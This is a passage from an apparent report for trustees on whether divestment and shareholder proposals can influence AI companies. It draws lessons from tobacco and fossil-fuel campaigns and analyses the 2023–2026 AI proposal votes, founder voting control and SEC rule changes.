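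Philip Morris's talking points for Yale in 1991 included the slippery-slope argument that a university that sold its tobacco shares would soon have to sell its alcohol shares and many others. They also cited John Simon, who co-wrote *The Ethical Investor*. Yale Daily News reports that Simon had argued in a 1983 letter to The New York Times that shareholders could do more by voting and speaking out than by selling, at least over South Africa. Simon was advising conscientious shareholders, but Philip Morris used his argument to discourage them from selling. Trustees therefore have some reason to be suspicious when a company under pressure recommends engagement.

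The company argued that trustees of state pension funds must put their members' returns first. Lawmakers or officials in at least 25 states faced calls to sell tobacco shares, but only seven states did so. Greenhalgh (2018), in *The investment of public funds in tobacco*, reviews research on the documents and finds that the industry feared for its social standing and expected divestment to add to the stigma against it. Losing the money was a lesser concern for the company.

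This is some of the best available evidence for the stigma argument, because the company had little reason to exaggerate its fears internally. But staff whose job is to protect its reputation have reasons to find threats, and the company could have been wrong about what would hurt it.

Shareholder activists spent 11 years asking Philip Morris to put health warnings on all the cigarettes it sold abroad. When it suddenly proposed its own labelling plan, they celebrated. Wander and Malone (2006), in *Making big tobacco give in*, found in the documents that the company's president had privately explained how it would concede little and gain a great deal, including better publicity and political credibility. They conclude that negotiating with a tobacco company can help it sell cigarettes without improving public health.

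Their conclusion may be too pessimistic about the labels, since a smoker who had never seen a warning could still learn from one. But anyone who persuades an AI company to adopt a safety policy should ask what the company gets in return. If it can use the policy to argue against a stricter law, the public could end up less safe.

### Tobacco's profits and tobacco's customers

The California pension fund CalPERS decided in 2000 to sell most of its tobacco shares, which had fallen by more than 45 percent in two years. Many people expected lawsuits to ruin the industry, but it survived, and between the end of 2002 and the middle of 2016, $100 in tobacco shares worldwide grew to about $1,014, while $100 in the whole market grew to about $262, according to CalPERS's *Review of Tobacco Restrictions* (2016). By the end of 2014 the decision had cost the fund more than $3 billion. Axios' *Anti-tobacco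 policy has cost California pensioners bigly* gives a later estimate of $3.68 billion and reports that divesting over South Africa had cost CalPERS $4.94 billion.

CalPERS's staff found no sign that its sale of tobacco shares had affected the industry's market value, access to capital or financial results. They also saw no convincing case that divestment reduced smoking, which had been falling steadily in the United States since the 1960s. The staff weren't neutral, since they were arguing for buying the shares back, but events support their conclusions. They also doubted that engagement would achieve much, because no tobacco company was likely to agree to sell drastically less tobacco. CBS News' *CalPERS Votes To Sell All Tobacco Stocks* reports that the investment committee rejected their advice by 9 votes to 3 and sold the remaining $550 million in tobacco investments.

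People did smoke less, but tax increases, advertising restrictions and indoor smoking bans explain this better than divestment does. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024) found that the leading listed companies' cigarette sales fell steadily from 2008 to 2023, and that newer products still brought in little. The companies stayed profitable largely by charging more per cigarette.

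The order of events also counts against the idea that divestment led to these laws. American cigarette packets have carried warnings since 1966, and cigarette advertisements disappeared from television there in 1971. The American Medical Association didn't sell its tobacco shares until 1986, and Harvard didn't until 1990. CalPERS sold two years after tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Norway's sovereign wealth fund stopped investing in tobacco in 2010, the insurer AXA in 2016 and the bank BNP Paribas in 2017.

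Sometimes the law led investors to divest. Under guidelines to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, governments should not invest in the industry, and Norway followed them. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Requiring Divestment of Tobacco Stocks* (1997) bars public pension funds from making new investments in companies that get more than 15 percent of their revenue from tobacco. The state still maintains the exclusion list. PERAC's *Tobacco Company List* (2026), issued in April, includes Philip Morris International and its former parent, Altria.

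Divestment probably helped keep tobacco disreputable once it had become so. Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher whom CalPERS consulted, argues that such decisions make the industry seem less normal and so discourage young people from starting to smoke. This is plausible, but the effect would be very hard to separate from that of everything else young people were hearing about smoking.

### What fossil fuel pledges add up to

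Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania started asking for fossil fuel divestment in 2011. The writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org took the idea to campuses across the country the following year. They asked universities to stop buying shares in the 200 companies with the largest coal, oil and gas reserves, and to sell what they had within five years. Swarthmore's board refused. Harvard also refused in 2013, but in 2021 it announced that it no longer invested directly in companies that explore for fossil fuels and would let its remaining indirect investments run out.

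Campaigners now count more than 1,600 institutions with over $40 trillion in assets that have made some commitment to divest. The $40 trillion is everything these institutions own, including government bonds and office buildings, so it is almost useless as a measure of how much they sold. Ireland's state fund, for example, had less than 1 percent of its money in fossil fuel companies. Some commitments cover only coal, and some institutions had no fossil fuel shares to sell. If a pension fund with $1 billion promised to sell all its AI shares, a similar count would add $1 billion to the total whether the fund owned $350 million of them or none.

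The fossil fuel campaign seems to have affected public debate more than finance. *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (Schifeling and Hoffman, 2019) analysed tens of thousands of news articles from 2011 to 2015. It found that divestment itself gained limited traction, but milder ideas from the margins of the American debate, such as a carbon tax, got more attention and came to seem more respectable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. *Impacts of the Fossil Fuel Divestment Movement* (Bergman, 2018) similarly found small direct effects on finance and larger ones on public discussion, including the question of whether trustees may take climate change into account.

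Despite the newspaper coverage, the United States still has no national carbon tax. Its largest climate law, passed in 2022, mainly subsidised clean energy, and Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025. The world burned more fossil fuel in 2024 than when the Swarthmore students began campaigning. The campaign may have slowed the increase, but the totals can't show whether it did, because cheaper solar panels, wars and economic growth all affected them much more.

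### ExxonMobil after the board contest

The best-known victory for shareholder engagement came at ExxonMobil. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that held about 0.02 percent of the oil company's shares, nominated four people for its board. Three of them won seats on the twelve-member board in May 2021.

Engine No. 1 had about $40 million of shares, less than half of what the trustees hold in the four big technology companies. It won because much larger investors agreed with it, including the big index fund managers and several public pension funds. They had financial reasons to agree, since ExxonMobil had lost $22 billion in 2020 and Engine No. 1 argued that it had wasted money on expensive oil projects and had no plan for a world that used less oil. Investors who cared only about returns could therefore vote for the same candidates as those who cared about the climate.

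ExxonMobil changed less than the headlines suggested it would. In January 2022 it announced an ambition to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but most of the emissions from oil come from customers burning it. In 2024 it completed its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large Texan oil producer, for about $60 billion. In late 2025 it planned to produce 5.5 million barrels of oil and gas a day by 2030, more than it produced when the new directors arrived, and it cut its planned spending on low-carbon projects by about a third.

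The new directors may have prevented something worse or made the company spend more carefully. But they were a minority of the board, and oil prices rose sharply when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, making oil projects look profitable again. The company then followed its financial interest, which now conflicted with the moral case.

ExxonMobil also became harder for shareholders to pressure. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over a proposal for faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the proposal, but the company continued the case against Arjuna until Arjuna promised not to file anything similar. In 2025 ExxonMobil began letting small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends.

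A similar alliance is possible over AI. Amazon is spending more cash than it brings in, and some shareholders with no moral objection to AI must wonder whether they will get the money back. They might support directors who favoured slower spending. But they would want faster spending again as soon as AI looked profitable enough, and directors chosen to save money could start by cutting the safety team.

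### Investors who pressed together, and a church that left

Climate Action 100+ began in 2017 as an attempt to organise engagement on a large scale. Its members agreed to press the world's biggest corporate emitters to cut emissions, disclose more and make their boards responsible for climate risk. At its largest it had about 700 members managing $68 trillion. By 2023, around three quarters of the companies it targeted had promised to reach net zero by 2050, but far fewer had changed their spending plans to match.

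In 2023 the group asked its members to move from seeking disclosure to pressing for emissions cuts. Early in 2024, the asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left, as did the bond manager PIMCO, and BlackRock transferred its membership to its international business. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting and engagement. Republican politicians were also attacking the managers and accused the group of breaking competition law. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, claiming they had used their shares in competing coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. The group continues with fewer large American members.

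Investors in AI might most want to ask several developers to slow down together, so that none loses customers to the others. That could look to an American court like shareholders organising competitors to restrict output. Asking every developer to publish its safety tests would be much safer legally.

The Church of England's investment bodies tried engagement first. In 2018 the church's governing assembly voted to divest by 2023 from any fossil fuel company that wasn't on course to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement. Its Pensions Board helped lead Climate Action 100+'s talks with Shell, which produced one of the largest concessions investors had ever won from an oil company. In December 2018 Shell agreed to set short-term carbon targets and link executives' pay to them.

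Then oil became more profitable, and in June 2023 Shell dropped its plan to let oil production shrink gradually. The same month, the church's investment bodies said they would exclude Shell, BP, ExxonMobil and the other big oil companies because none of them had met the standard. In March 2024 Shell weakened its carbon target for 2030 and abandoned the one for 2035. That year, after two years of similar talks, the Dutch healthcare workers' pension fund PFZW sold its shares in about 310 fossil fuel companies and kept its shares in seven that it thought had convincing plans.

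The church's deadline led it to divest when Shell changed course, but didn't make Shell keep its promises. Shell returned to oil when oil became profitable enough, despite the talks, targets, pay incentives and threat of public divestment. An AI company that had voluntarily promised to delay a dangerous model would face the same kind of pressure to break its promise when a competitor released one first.

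### Whether stigma leads to law

In *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) make the strongest claim for divestment's political effect. They reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over South Africa, tobacco and Darfur, and found that almost all had successfully lobbied for laws restricting the companies they targeted. They expected stigma to hurt fossil fuel companies more than investors selling their holdings would.

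The review can't show what lawmakers would have done without the campaigns, because public anger can produce both a divestment campaign and a law. People also write about the campaigns that became famous, and a campaign is more likely to become famous if its cause later wins in Congress.

South Africa fits the theory best. Universities and states divested before the law passed, and their sales raised a foreign issue in places from which Congress would otherwise have heard little about it. There is good evidence that one tobacco company feared stigma, but much of the tobacco divestment came after the important laws. Researchers have measured a shift in public debate about fossil fuels, but restrictive laws have mostly not followed, apart from a few, like Ireland's, that are themselves about divestment. Divestment can probably help a political movement that is already strong, but there is little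 reason to think it can replace one.

Some of the conditions that helped these campaigns also exist for AI. Universities, churches and public pension funds own a lot of shares in AI companies, so campaigners could approach the same institutions. AI companies also depend on being respectable, because they need governments to approve their data centres and buy their products, and talented people to work for them. But like Philip Morris, they fund university research, which gives them a way to discourage universities from divesting.

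A campaign over AI risk lacks other conditions for success. Seidman cites work by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, who found that international campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people, with a short and clear chain of responsibility, or unequal treatment under the law. Apartheid was an obvious case of both. An AI catastrophe would involve bodily harm, but it has no victims yet, and the causal chain from a training run to a future disaster is long and disputed. Campaigners who wanted clear victims would have to focus on present harms, such as the use of AI in war, and might then win laws that did nothing about the dangers the trustees fear most.

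The anti-apartheid movement also had a simple demand, which was that companies leave South Africa. Activists avoided arguing about which company treated its workers better because they lacked the information and thought the details would weaken public outrage. Anyone could see whether a company had left, and leaving cost most companies very little. "Stop building more powerful AI" is about as simple, but meeting that demand would mean giving up the business that AI companies are spending most of their money on. "Test your models properly" would cost them less, but campaigners would have to argue about details that only the companies know.

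Time is also short, and fifteen years passed between the bishop's proposal at General Motors and the Anti-Apartheid Act. Lawmakers can also act on AI without a divestment campaign, as the European Union did when it adopted its AI Act in 2024. So trustees who want a law would do better to start by asking for one. Selling their shares publicly would add most to that request if they announced the sale while lawmakers were considering a particular bill and called for that bill to pass.

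## Shareholder proposals on AI and how they fared

Shareholders have been voting on proposals about AI since 2023, and none has won a majority. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of the votes at their companies, so the totals understate support among other shareholders. But the AI proposals there would have failed even without the founders' votes, and hardly any of the proposals concerned the catastrophes the trustees fear.

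### How a proposal gets on the ballot

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets a shareholder put a proposal of up to 500 words in the proxy statement, the document a company sends out before its annual meeting. The shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of voting shares for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The trustees would easily qualify. The retired teacher, whose ten shares cost $2,000, would have to wait three years and would not qualify if their value had fallen below that amount.

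Proposals usually have to reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Alphabet filed its latest proxy statement on April 24, 2026, so the trustees have until about Christmas to submit a proposal for the 2027 meeting. The company can leave out a proposal that arrives late, lacks proof of ownership, interferes with ordinary business decisions or covers something the company already does.

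Most votes on shareholder proposals are only advisory because state law puts the board in charge of the company. A board can ignore a proposal that wins a majority, but its members may lose support at the next election of directors. Proxy advisers, the firms that advise large investors on how to vote, often recommend opposing directors who ignore a majority.

A company can refuse to print a proposal again if it received less than 5 percent support at its only recent vote, less than 15 percent at its second, or less than 25 percent at its third or any later one.

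### The votes from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, 21 percent of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on the risks of misinformation created or spread with AI. In February 2024, the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, asked Apple to report on how it used AI and to publish any ethical guidelines it followed. That proposal got 37.5 percent of votes, and a similar one at Netflix got about 43 percent.

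These were very good results for a new topic. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, suggests that several media companies received AI proposals in 2024 because Hollywood's writers and actors had just been on strike, partly over AI. Since then, filers have concentrated on technology companies. Glass Lewis calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026.

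AI proposals became more common even as support for them fell. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 across all American companies in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Support in 2026 ranged from 0 to 26 percent, with a median of about 10 percent.

Microsoft is useful for comparison because no founder controls its votes. At its meeting in December 2025, according to Microsoft (2025), shareholders voted on six proposals:

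| Request to Microsoft, December 2025 | Support |
|---|---|
| Report on data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.48% |
| Report on human rights due diligence | 26.34% |
| Report on oversight of the data used in AI | 13.36% |
| Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.75% |
| Audit of censorship risks in its European security programme | 0.79% |
| Report on censorship risks in generative AI | 0.69% |

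The human rights due diligence proposal is back on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting on December 8, 2026. A Catholic religious order filed it with 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million of the company's stock, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The previous year's 60 filers held $80 million, slightly less than the trustees have in the four big technology companies. Their proposal won 1.3 billion votes, from shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A small group of investors with relatively little stock can therefore put a question to a company's other owners, even if it can't make them agree.

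### What shareholders asked for

The proposals cover many subjects and come from filers with very different politics. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, asked Alphabet for a yearly report on the data it uses to build AI. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records that the group wanted a report that "assesses the risks to the Company's operations and finances, and to public welfare" from unethical or improper use of outside data. Alphabet could leave out trade secrets and keep the cost reasonable. This modest request got more support than any other AI proposal at Alphabet.

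The order and its co-filers want Microsoft to produce a report "assessing the effectiveness of its human rights due diligence". In particular, they want to know whether customers such as armies use Microsoft's AI and cloud services to commit abuses. Both campaigners against autonomous weapons and shareholders worried about lawsuits could vote for the proposal.

Other filers raised energy and water, because data centres use a lot of both. At Amazon, 18.4 percent supported a report on how AI and data centres will affect its existing targets for cutting emissions. Walmart's shareholders voted on a proposal about the effects of automation on its workforce. The pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the charter of its board's audit committee, and a Canadian investment manager asked the company for a report on AI-generated misinformation. In June, Shopify's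 shareholders rejected a proposal on responsible AI that its board had dismissed as a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*).

The trustees would look for proposals about losing control of an AI system, AI helping someone make a biological weapon, or building superintelligence. None of the ten proposals Alphabet's shareholders voted on in June 2026 was about these subjects, and neither were any of Microsoft's six in December 2025. Neither Glass Lewis nor Zepralka and colleagues mention any in their surveys of AI proposals across the market. The closest subjects they cover are military AI and dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses.

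Low support for existing proposals is therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on catastrophic risk. They might take it more seriously than misinformation because it threatens everything they own, or they might think it too speculative for an annual meeting. A proposal asking the company to report which test results would make it stop training a model would resemble the data request, which asked for information and left decisions to the board. A proposal demanding that the company stop would probably get much less support.

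### What the founders' votes hide

Alphabet has three kinds of shares. Ordinary voting shares carry one vote each, the shares it gives employees carry none, and a small class held by insiders carries ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the ten-vote shares, which gives them 52.9 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta. Page and Brin together own less than a fifth of Alphabet's economic value, and Zuckerberg owns less than a fifth of Meta's.

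The founders of both companies sit on the boards that opposed the AI proposals, so it is safe to assume they voted against them. If everyone votes, shareholders other than the founders hold 47.1 percent of the votes at Alphabet. All of the 12.3 percent support for the data proposal must have come from these shareholders, so about 26 percent of their votes (12.3 ÷ 47.1) were in favor. By the same calculation, the proposal for audit committee oversight, which received 3.7 percent overall, won about 8 percent of their votes.

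*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, shows that shareholders cast about 12.4 billion of a possible 14.2 billion votes on these proposals, including abstentions. The founders have about 7.5 billion votes, so if they used them all, they cast roughly 60 percent of the total. The data proposal got 1.5 billion votes, equal to 31 percent of the remaining 4.9 billion, and the proposal for audit committee oversight got about 9 percent.

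The table shows how these corrections change the results at Alphabet. The last column comes from the analysis, which removes every ten-vote share, including those held by other insiders.

| Alphabet proposal, June 2026 | Reported | Without founders, ignoring turnout | Without founders, counting votes cast | Without any ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 31.2% | 66.2% | 78.6% | 95.9% |
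| Data used to train AI | 12.3% | 26.1% | 30.9% | 37.6% |
| AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 19.7% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| Climate goals and data centres | 7.4% | 15.7% | 18.5% | 22.6% |
| AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 7.9% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Water use and AI | 1.5% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The last column may slightly overstate support, perhaps because some of the insiders' shares went unvoted. It implies that 96 percent of the other votes supported one share, one vote, and shareholders are rarely so united. The column that counts only votes cast and removes only the founders is probably the fairest guide.

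On that measure, most other shareholders supported the proposal to remove the founders' extra votes, and the founders' own votes defeated it. The AI proposals would have failed without the founders' votes, because more than two thirds of the other votes on even the most popular one were against it or abstentions. So far, Page and Brin's votes do not explain the lack of progress on AI.

Excluding the founders' votes also removes most of the difference between companies. The emissions proposal got 18.4 percent at Amazon, where no founder has a majority of the votes. It got 7.4 percent at Alphabet and 6.9 percent at Meta, which, ignoring turnout, is about 16 and 18 percent of the votes the founders don't hold. Shareholders other than the founders seem to have viewed the proposal similarly at all three companies.

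Support for the data proposal at Meta becomes 26 percent, the same as at Alphabet, but a similar request at Microsoft got 13 percent. The reason for the difference isn't clear, though the votes were six months apart and investors may trust Microsoft more with data.

Founder control can also keep a proposal from coming back. Alphabet could leave the data proposal off its 2027 ballot, even though nearly a third of the votes not cast by the founders supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal did well enough to return, but shareholders had already voted on it in 2025, so the SEC's threshold for bringing it back is now 15 percent of all votes, including the founders'.

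Glass Lewis reports that a proposal at Amazon for an advisory council of workers on AI got 0.001 percent of the vote, a result too strange to use. The least popular proposal at Alphabet, on viewpoint diversity, got 0.16 percent, or 160 times as much. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, excludes from her vote totals a proposal made from the floor of Amazon's meeting. If that was the workers' council proposal, most shareholders had voted in advance without seeing it, so the figure doesn't measure their support for it. If Glass Lewis averaged it with nine other AI proposals, removing it would raise the 2026 average from 7.6 to about 8.4 percent.

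### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023 Anthropic described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that would eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust is meant to put safety ahead of profit, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without its agreement. An investor worried about AI might hold voting shares partly to vote against changes that would weaken the trust.

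Investors who bought Anthropic's shares when it listed in November 2026 will have to hold at least $25,000 worth for a year before they can file a proposal. The non-voting shares that Google and others bought don't qualify.

OpenAI isn't listed, so its investors can't use Rule 14a-8. When it reorganised in October 2025, it announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would own about 26 percent of the new company and be able to appoint and remove all its directors. Microsoft got about 27 percent. Anyone who wants to influence OpenAI's board has to persuade the foundation. That may be easier than persuading thousands of shareholders, but a pension fund with an indirect stake has no formal role.

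### The SEC steps back

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal normally asked the SEC's staff first. If the staff agreed, they told the company in a no-action letter that they wouldn't recommend enforcement against it. The shareholder could argue back, so the staff heard both sides, fairly quickly and without charge.

During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, Microsoft excluded a shareholder proposal without seeking advice from SEC staff, which Hutchinson and Ramonas described as rare in *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan*. On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that they wouldn't respond to most requests for advice in the 2026 season, citing the backlog from the shutdown and the extensive guidance already available. Companies still had to give notice when they excluded a proposal, but they could decide for themselves whether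 to exclude it.

Westcott, whose firm advises companies on shareholder votes, finds that companies excluded 22 percent of shareholder proposals in 2026, compared with 24 percent in 2025. Many investors had expected companies to exclude every proposal they disliked. Most did not, some perhaps because they feared being sued.

Amazon is the important exception. In 2025 it tried to leave twelve shareholder proposals out of its proxy statement. The SEC's staff let it exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to leave out seven of thirteen, including one on responsible AI, and none of the seven went to a vote. If the staff had ruled as they did in 2025, two or three of the seven would probably have gone to a vote. The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged shareholders to vote against the directors responsible, who still received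 90 to 94 percent of the vote.

Shareholders can sue over their proposals. Westcott describes six such lawsuits in 2026, none about AI. Three companies settled, New York State's pension fund won a court order against BJ's Wholesale Club, and two filers lost. Unlike a large pension fund, a convent or a retired teacher usually can't afford a lawyer for this.

Zepralka and colleagues counted about 789 shareholder proposals submitted in 2026, down from 951 in 2025. The SEC's withdrawal can't explain all of the drop, which came almost entirely from environmental, social and executive pay proposals, while corporate governance proposals rose slightly. As You Sow, a group that files many environmental proposals, blamed growing political hostility and SEC guidance from February 2025 that made such proposals easier to exclude. It said filers were turning to private talks instead. Proposals on AI increased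 despite the overall decline.

SEC staff have decided to end no-action responses entirely, according to Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026). The SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8 on September 16, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the commission's legal authority and that state law and companies' own documents should govern shareholder proposals instead. The SEC's plan would also give companies more freedom to use the proxies they hold to vote on proposals made from the floor, unless a shareholder opts out.

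The rule is still in force. On December 1, James McRitchie, who filed about 17 proposals in 2026, was asking Congress to defend it (McRitchie 2026, *Lobby Day*). Its replacement might resemble the rule in Texas, where companies can require a filer to own $1 million of shares, or 3 percent of the company, for six months, and to solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the shares. The trustees have the $1 million, but contacting the owners of two thirds of Alphabet's or Amazon's votes would cost them far more than writing a 500-word proposal does now.

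### Why support fell

Average support fell by 11.6 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 and by 2.2 points between 2025 and 2026, and the causes look different.

Support for repeated proposals hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The data proposal went from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet and from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta, while the emissions report proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1 to 18.4 percent. Average support fell mostly because new proposals did badly, such as the water proposal at Alphabet, which received 1.5 percent, and the workers' council proposal at Amazon, which received almost no support. The average is a poor measure of how much investors worry about AI because it depends on which proposals are filed each year.

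The mix of proposals probably also explains part of the larger fall, since a few proposals with very little support will lower the average. In 2025, for example, a proposal on Alphabet's ballot for a report on discrimination by generative AI got about 0.5 percent of the vote, according to results reproduced by Equibles.

Proxy advisers also changed their recommendations. ISS, the largest, supported 43 percent of environmental and social proposals in 2024 but only 10 percent in 2025 and 13 percent in 2026, according to Westcott. Cooley finds that social proposals averaged 34 percent support in 2026 when ISS backed them and 10 percent when it didn't. If ISS's advice caused the whole 24-point gap, a fall in its backing from 43 to 10 percent would lower average support by about 8 points, which is most of the fall in support for AI proposals between 2024 and 2025.

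ISS's recommendation is unlikely to have caused the whole gap in support, since ISS presumably backs proposals that investors would have liked anyway. But its view does seem to matter at Alphabet and Meta, where it backed the conservative group's data proposal. At Alphabet, ISS opposed the left-leaning proposals on misinformation and board oversight, and they got less support than the data proposal.

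Large asset managers have also become more careful. In February 2025 the SEC warned that a big investor who presses a company's management might have to file a more demanding disclosure form, and many managers changed how they talk to companies. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers. Managers who want to avoid conflict with the federal government have a reason to vote with the board on social questions.

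The managers still sometimes oppose boards, though. Across the market, average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9 percent in 2026, the highest in recent years (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). Most of that support went to governance proposals, such as those on shareholders' voting rights. Support for environmental and social proposals levelled off at about 10 percent after falling for four years. So the managers' retreat fits the larger of the two falls in support for AI proposals better than the smaller one. Vote totals don't show who voted which way, so we can't tell from them how much of that fall the retreat explains.

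Companies usually blame bad drafting when these proposals fail, and they are partly right. Glass Lewis thinks investors won't override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Audit committees already have a lot to do, so shareholders who want better oversight of AI might reasonably oppose a proposal that assigns it to them. Support for the two water proposals of 2026 also differed widely. At Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres, 22.5 percent supported a report on water risks, especially in places prone to drought, up from 10.4 percent a year earlier. The proposal at Alphabet got 1.5 percent, or about 4 percent excluding the founders' votes. Drafting can't explain all of that difference, because a water shortage threatens a data centre landlord much more than a search company.

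Votes on human rights proposals suggest that shareholders will support a request about AI when they can see who has been hurt. At Microsoft, two such proposals each received more than a quarter of the votes. At Palantir, which sells AI systems to armies and police, 56 percent of shareholders other than insiders supported a human rights assessment, according to a nun whose congregation was involved in filing the proposal. This is discouraging for the trustees, because the victims they are concerned about are hypothetical. Even the public-spirited voters in Broccardo and colleagues' model would reject a report on AI if they thought it had no benefits.

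### Whether companies changed because of a proposal

A shareholder proposal can succeed without winning a majority if the company makes concessions to avoid the vote or in response to it. Filers often claim credit for such concessions, but each claim needs to be checked against other pressures on the company to make the same change.

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, and then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes this proposal as the only one of the ten that could be said to have moved the company, but the committee almost certainly resulted from a shareholder lawsuit that accused Alphabet's leaders of letting it break competition law. In settling that suit earlier in 2025, Alphabet agreed to set up a board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over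 ten years.

Microsoft published its first transparency report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after a shareholder proposal for a report on misinformation won 21 percent of the vote. Microsoft had already promised the transparency report in July 2023, when the White House persuaded several AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments, so at most the vote made it more thorough.

The case over Israel is harder to judge. In early 2025 Microsoft reviewed how the Israeli military used its services and found no evidence that the military had used them to harm people. Shareholders had to file their proposal on human rights due diligence by about the end of June. In August, journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. The company began a second review, confirmed part of the story, and in September cut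 off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Shareholders voted on the proposal in December.

The filers say that the second review came only after the press reports, and that employees had been raising the same risks since 2024. Some of those employees lost their jobs after protesting. Journalists therefore have the strongest claim to have caused the change, followed by the employees. The proposal may have made Microsoft act faster, since its executives knew they would face questions at the annual meeting. In June 2026, between the two votes, Microsoft published a summary of the second review. The proposal's 26 percent of the vote may have helped prompt the summary, but it wasn't very informative. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complain that it left out the method and the specific findings, and didn't say whether anyone had used the data to choose targets in Gaza.

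Alphabet answered the water proposal by publishing a supplement to its proxy statement describing its water commitments. In this case, the filing almost certainly caused the disclosure, since Alphabet wrote the supplement to respond to the proposal. But the supplement mostly described what Alphabet said it was already doing.

Filers often withdraw a proposal in return for the company doing some of what they asked. They withdrew about a quarter of environmental and social proposals in 2026. Such deals seem to be rarer for AI proposals, about 90 percent of which have gone to a vote since 2024, so at most about 10 percent could have been withdrawn. The true number of deals over AI may be higher, since a shareholder who settles early may never make the proposal public.

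Companies have the most reason to settle when they expect an embarrassing vote. BJ's Wholesale Club seems to have reached agreements on emissions and deforestation after ISS recommended voting for both proposals. Alphabet and Meta have less reason to settle, because their founders can block any proposal they oppose. Investors who want a deal on AI safety might therefore do better to start with Microsoft or Amazon.

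The NLPC asked Microsoft to keep accepting shareholder proposals even if the SEC abolished its rule on them, and withdrew the request when the company agreed (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). The group has made the same request to Procter & Gamble and Oracle. Microsoft's promise is the clearest case of a proposal causing a change, because no law required it and the company made it in a settlement with the filer. The promise lasts through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*), so until then the trustees can use proposals to raise catastrophic risk with Microsoft's other shareholders, whatever the SEC decides.

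## What investors have done about AI outside the annual vote

In 2025 Norway's finance minister feared that the country's sovereign wealth fund would have to sell its shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon because of their work for the Israeli government. Parliament suspended the fund's exclusion rules before anyone applied them to the three companies. Other investors have sold much smaller stakes in AI companies, pressed companies in private, or funded AI start-ups partly in the hope of influencing them.

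### Norway's rule against contributing to serious wrongs

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, manages the Government Pension Fund Global, or oil fund, which invests the country's petroleum income. The fund is worth about $2.1 trillion and supplies about a quarter of the national budget, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). Its ethical guidelines barred some products outright, including tobacco and nuclear weapons. They also let the bank exclude a company if there was an unacceptable risk that it contributed to, or was responsible for, serious wrongs such as human rights abuses or violations of people's rights in war.

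The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* traces the test for whether an investor contributes to a company's wrongs back to a government committee of 2004. The committee held that investors are complicit only in wrongs that they could reasonably foresee and that have a systematic or causal link to the company's operations. It excluded matters over which the company has little control. A second committee, set up in 2020, extended the test to wrongs in a company's supply chain. The test does not require the bank to show that selling would reduce the harm, so it resembles a clean-hands rule. But it is forward-looking, so a company that has stopped doing wrong can stay in the fund.

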